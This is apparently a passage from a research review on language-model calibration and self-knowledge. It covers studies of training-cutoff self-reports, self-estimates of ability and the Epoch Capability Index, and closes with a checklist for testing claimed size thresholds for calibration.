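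The published end date of a model's training data may also be unreliable. Nie (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, built a test from 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, share prices and interest-rate decisions. Some models' self-reported knowledge extended up to seven quarters past the end of their measured knowledge. Nie concludes that neither the developer's date nor the model's self-report can show that an outcome was absent from a model's training data. Testing the model's knowledge month by month is safer.

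Most of the leading models in Nie's test underreported how many facts they could get right. GPT-5 got 76% of the facts right but labelled only 38% as known, and it was right on 61% of those it labelled as unknown. If these figures describe the same facts, it was right on almost all of those it labelled as known. It labelled too few facts as known, but its labels still separated facts it reliably got right from facts it got right less often.

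### Asking models to estimate their ability

Barkan and colleagues asked models from three families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, though most had an AUROC above chance. The researchers ordered the models in each family by general ability rather than size. AUROC showed no upward trend in the Llama and GPT families but seemed to improve in the Claude family, although most Claude models still had lower AUROCs than several of the Llama and GPT models. A researcher who tested only one family could therefore have concluded either that more capable models are better at predicting which tasks they can solve or that they are not, depending on the family.

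The error can reverse direction when models are asked a broader question. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) reports quick experiments from December 2026 in which recent models underestimated their overall ability. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 predicted similar scores for themselves on the Epoch Capability Index, a measure of general ability, even though Fable is Anthropic's strongest public model and Haiku belongs to its lowest tier. Models could identify their family, such as Claude, but not their tier or version.

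The models barely changed their estimates even when they could use the web and write code to test themselves. When they did, it was mostly because they worked out when their training data ended and assumed they must be later models. Variengien suggests that a model's picture of itself may come more from text about earlier models than from its own performance.

Asking models to predict their own benchmark scores would be a poor way to test whether calibration emerges with size. If a strong model and a weak one predict the same score, the difference between their errors reflects only the difference in their abilities. A model can also be wrong about its version or its likely benchmark scores and still give well-calibrated answers to individual questions.

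The choice of benchmark also matters when a model is trained to estimate its own accuracy. Yax and colleagues trained models that learned to report their consistency early in training, but learned to predict their accuracy only later, and only on familiar kinds of question. A threshold for predicting accuracy could therefore appear on one benchmark and not on another.

### A checklist for claimed thresholds

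The checks below go from the least work to the most. The first four usually need only saved replies and probabilities, the next two need new tests of existing models, and the last may need new training.

1. State what is supposed to appear: a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy, better discrimination, or expressions of doubt.
2. Score the same replies again without a cut-off or an all-or-nothing rule.
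3. Compare the scores with those of a model that guesses or always gives the same reply.
4. Add margins of error and count how many comparisons the study made.
5. Limit replies to valid answers, and change the order of the options.
6. Report easy and hard questions separately, and try questions of a different kind.
7. Add sizes on both sides of the threshold, repeat the training runs if possible, and plot the results against training loss as well as size.

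The first check shows that the 52B entry is about which of two measures of confidence is better, not whether calibration appears. The second and fourth checks require reporting the difference between the two measures' errors at each size, with a margin of error, instead of just reporting which one was better.

Anthropic trained its four models on the same number of tokens, so the results cannot separate the effect of size from that of a lower training loss. Testing P(True) at several sizes between 12B and 52B, on more than one benchmark, would show whether its advantage begins at the same size on each.

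In the diary experiment, models had to recall every entry in an invented person's diary. If small errors had built up as in the example with 20 details, long diaries should have caused more failures than short ones, but they did not. Most of the errors were in the number of entries, so a better graded score would measure how far each model's count was from the right one.

Changing the format had a much larger effect. Flan-T5's threshold of about 780M parameters disappeared when each diary was a single training document, and OPT models did well at much smaller sizes even with separate documents. The 780M threshold therefore applies to Flan-T5 with separate documents and large datasets, and is not a general minimum size for knowing how much one knows.
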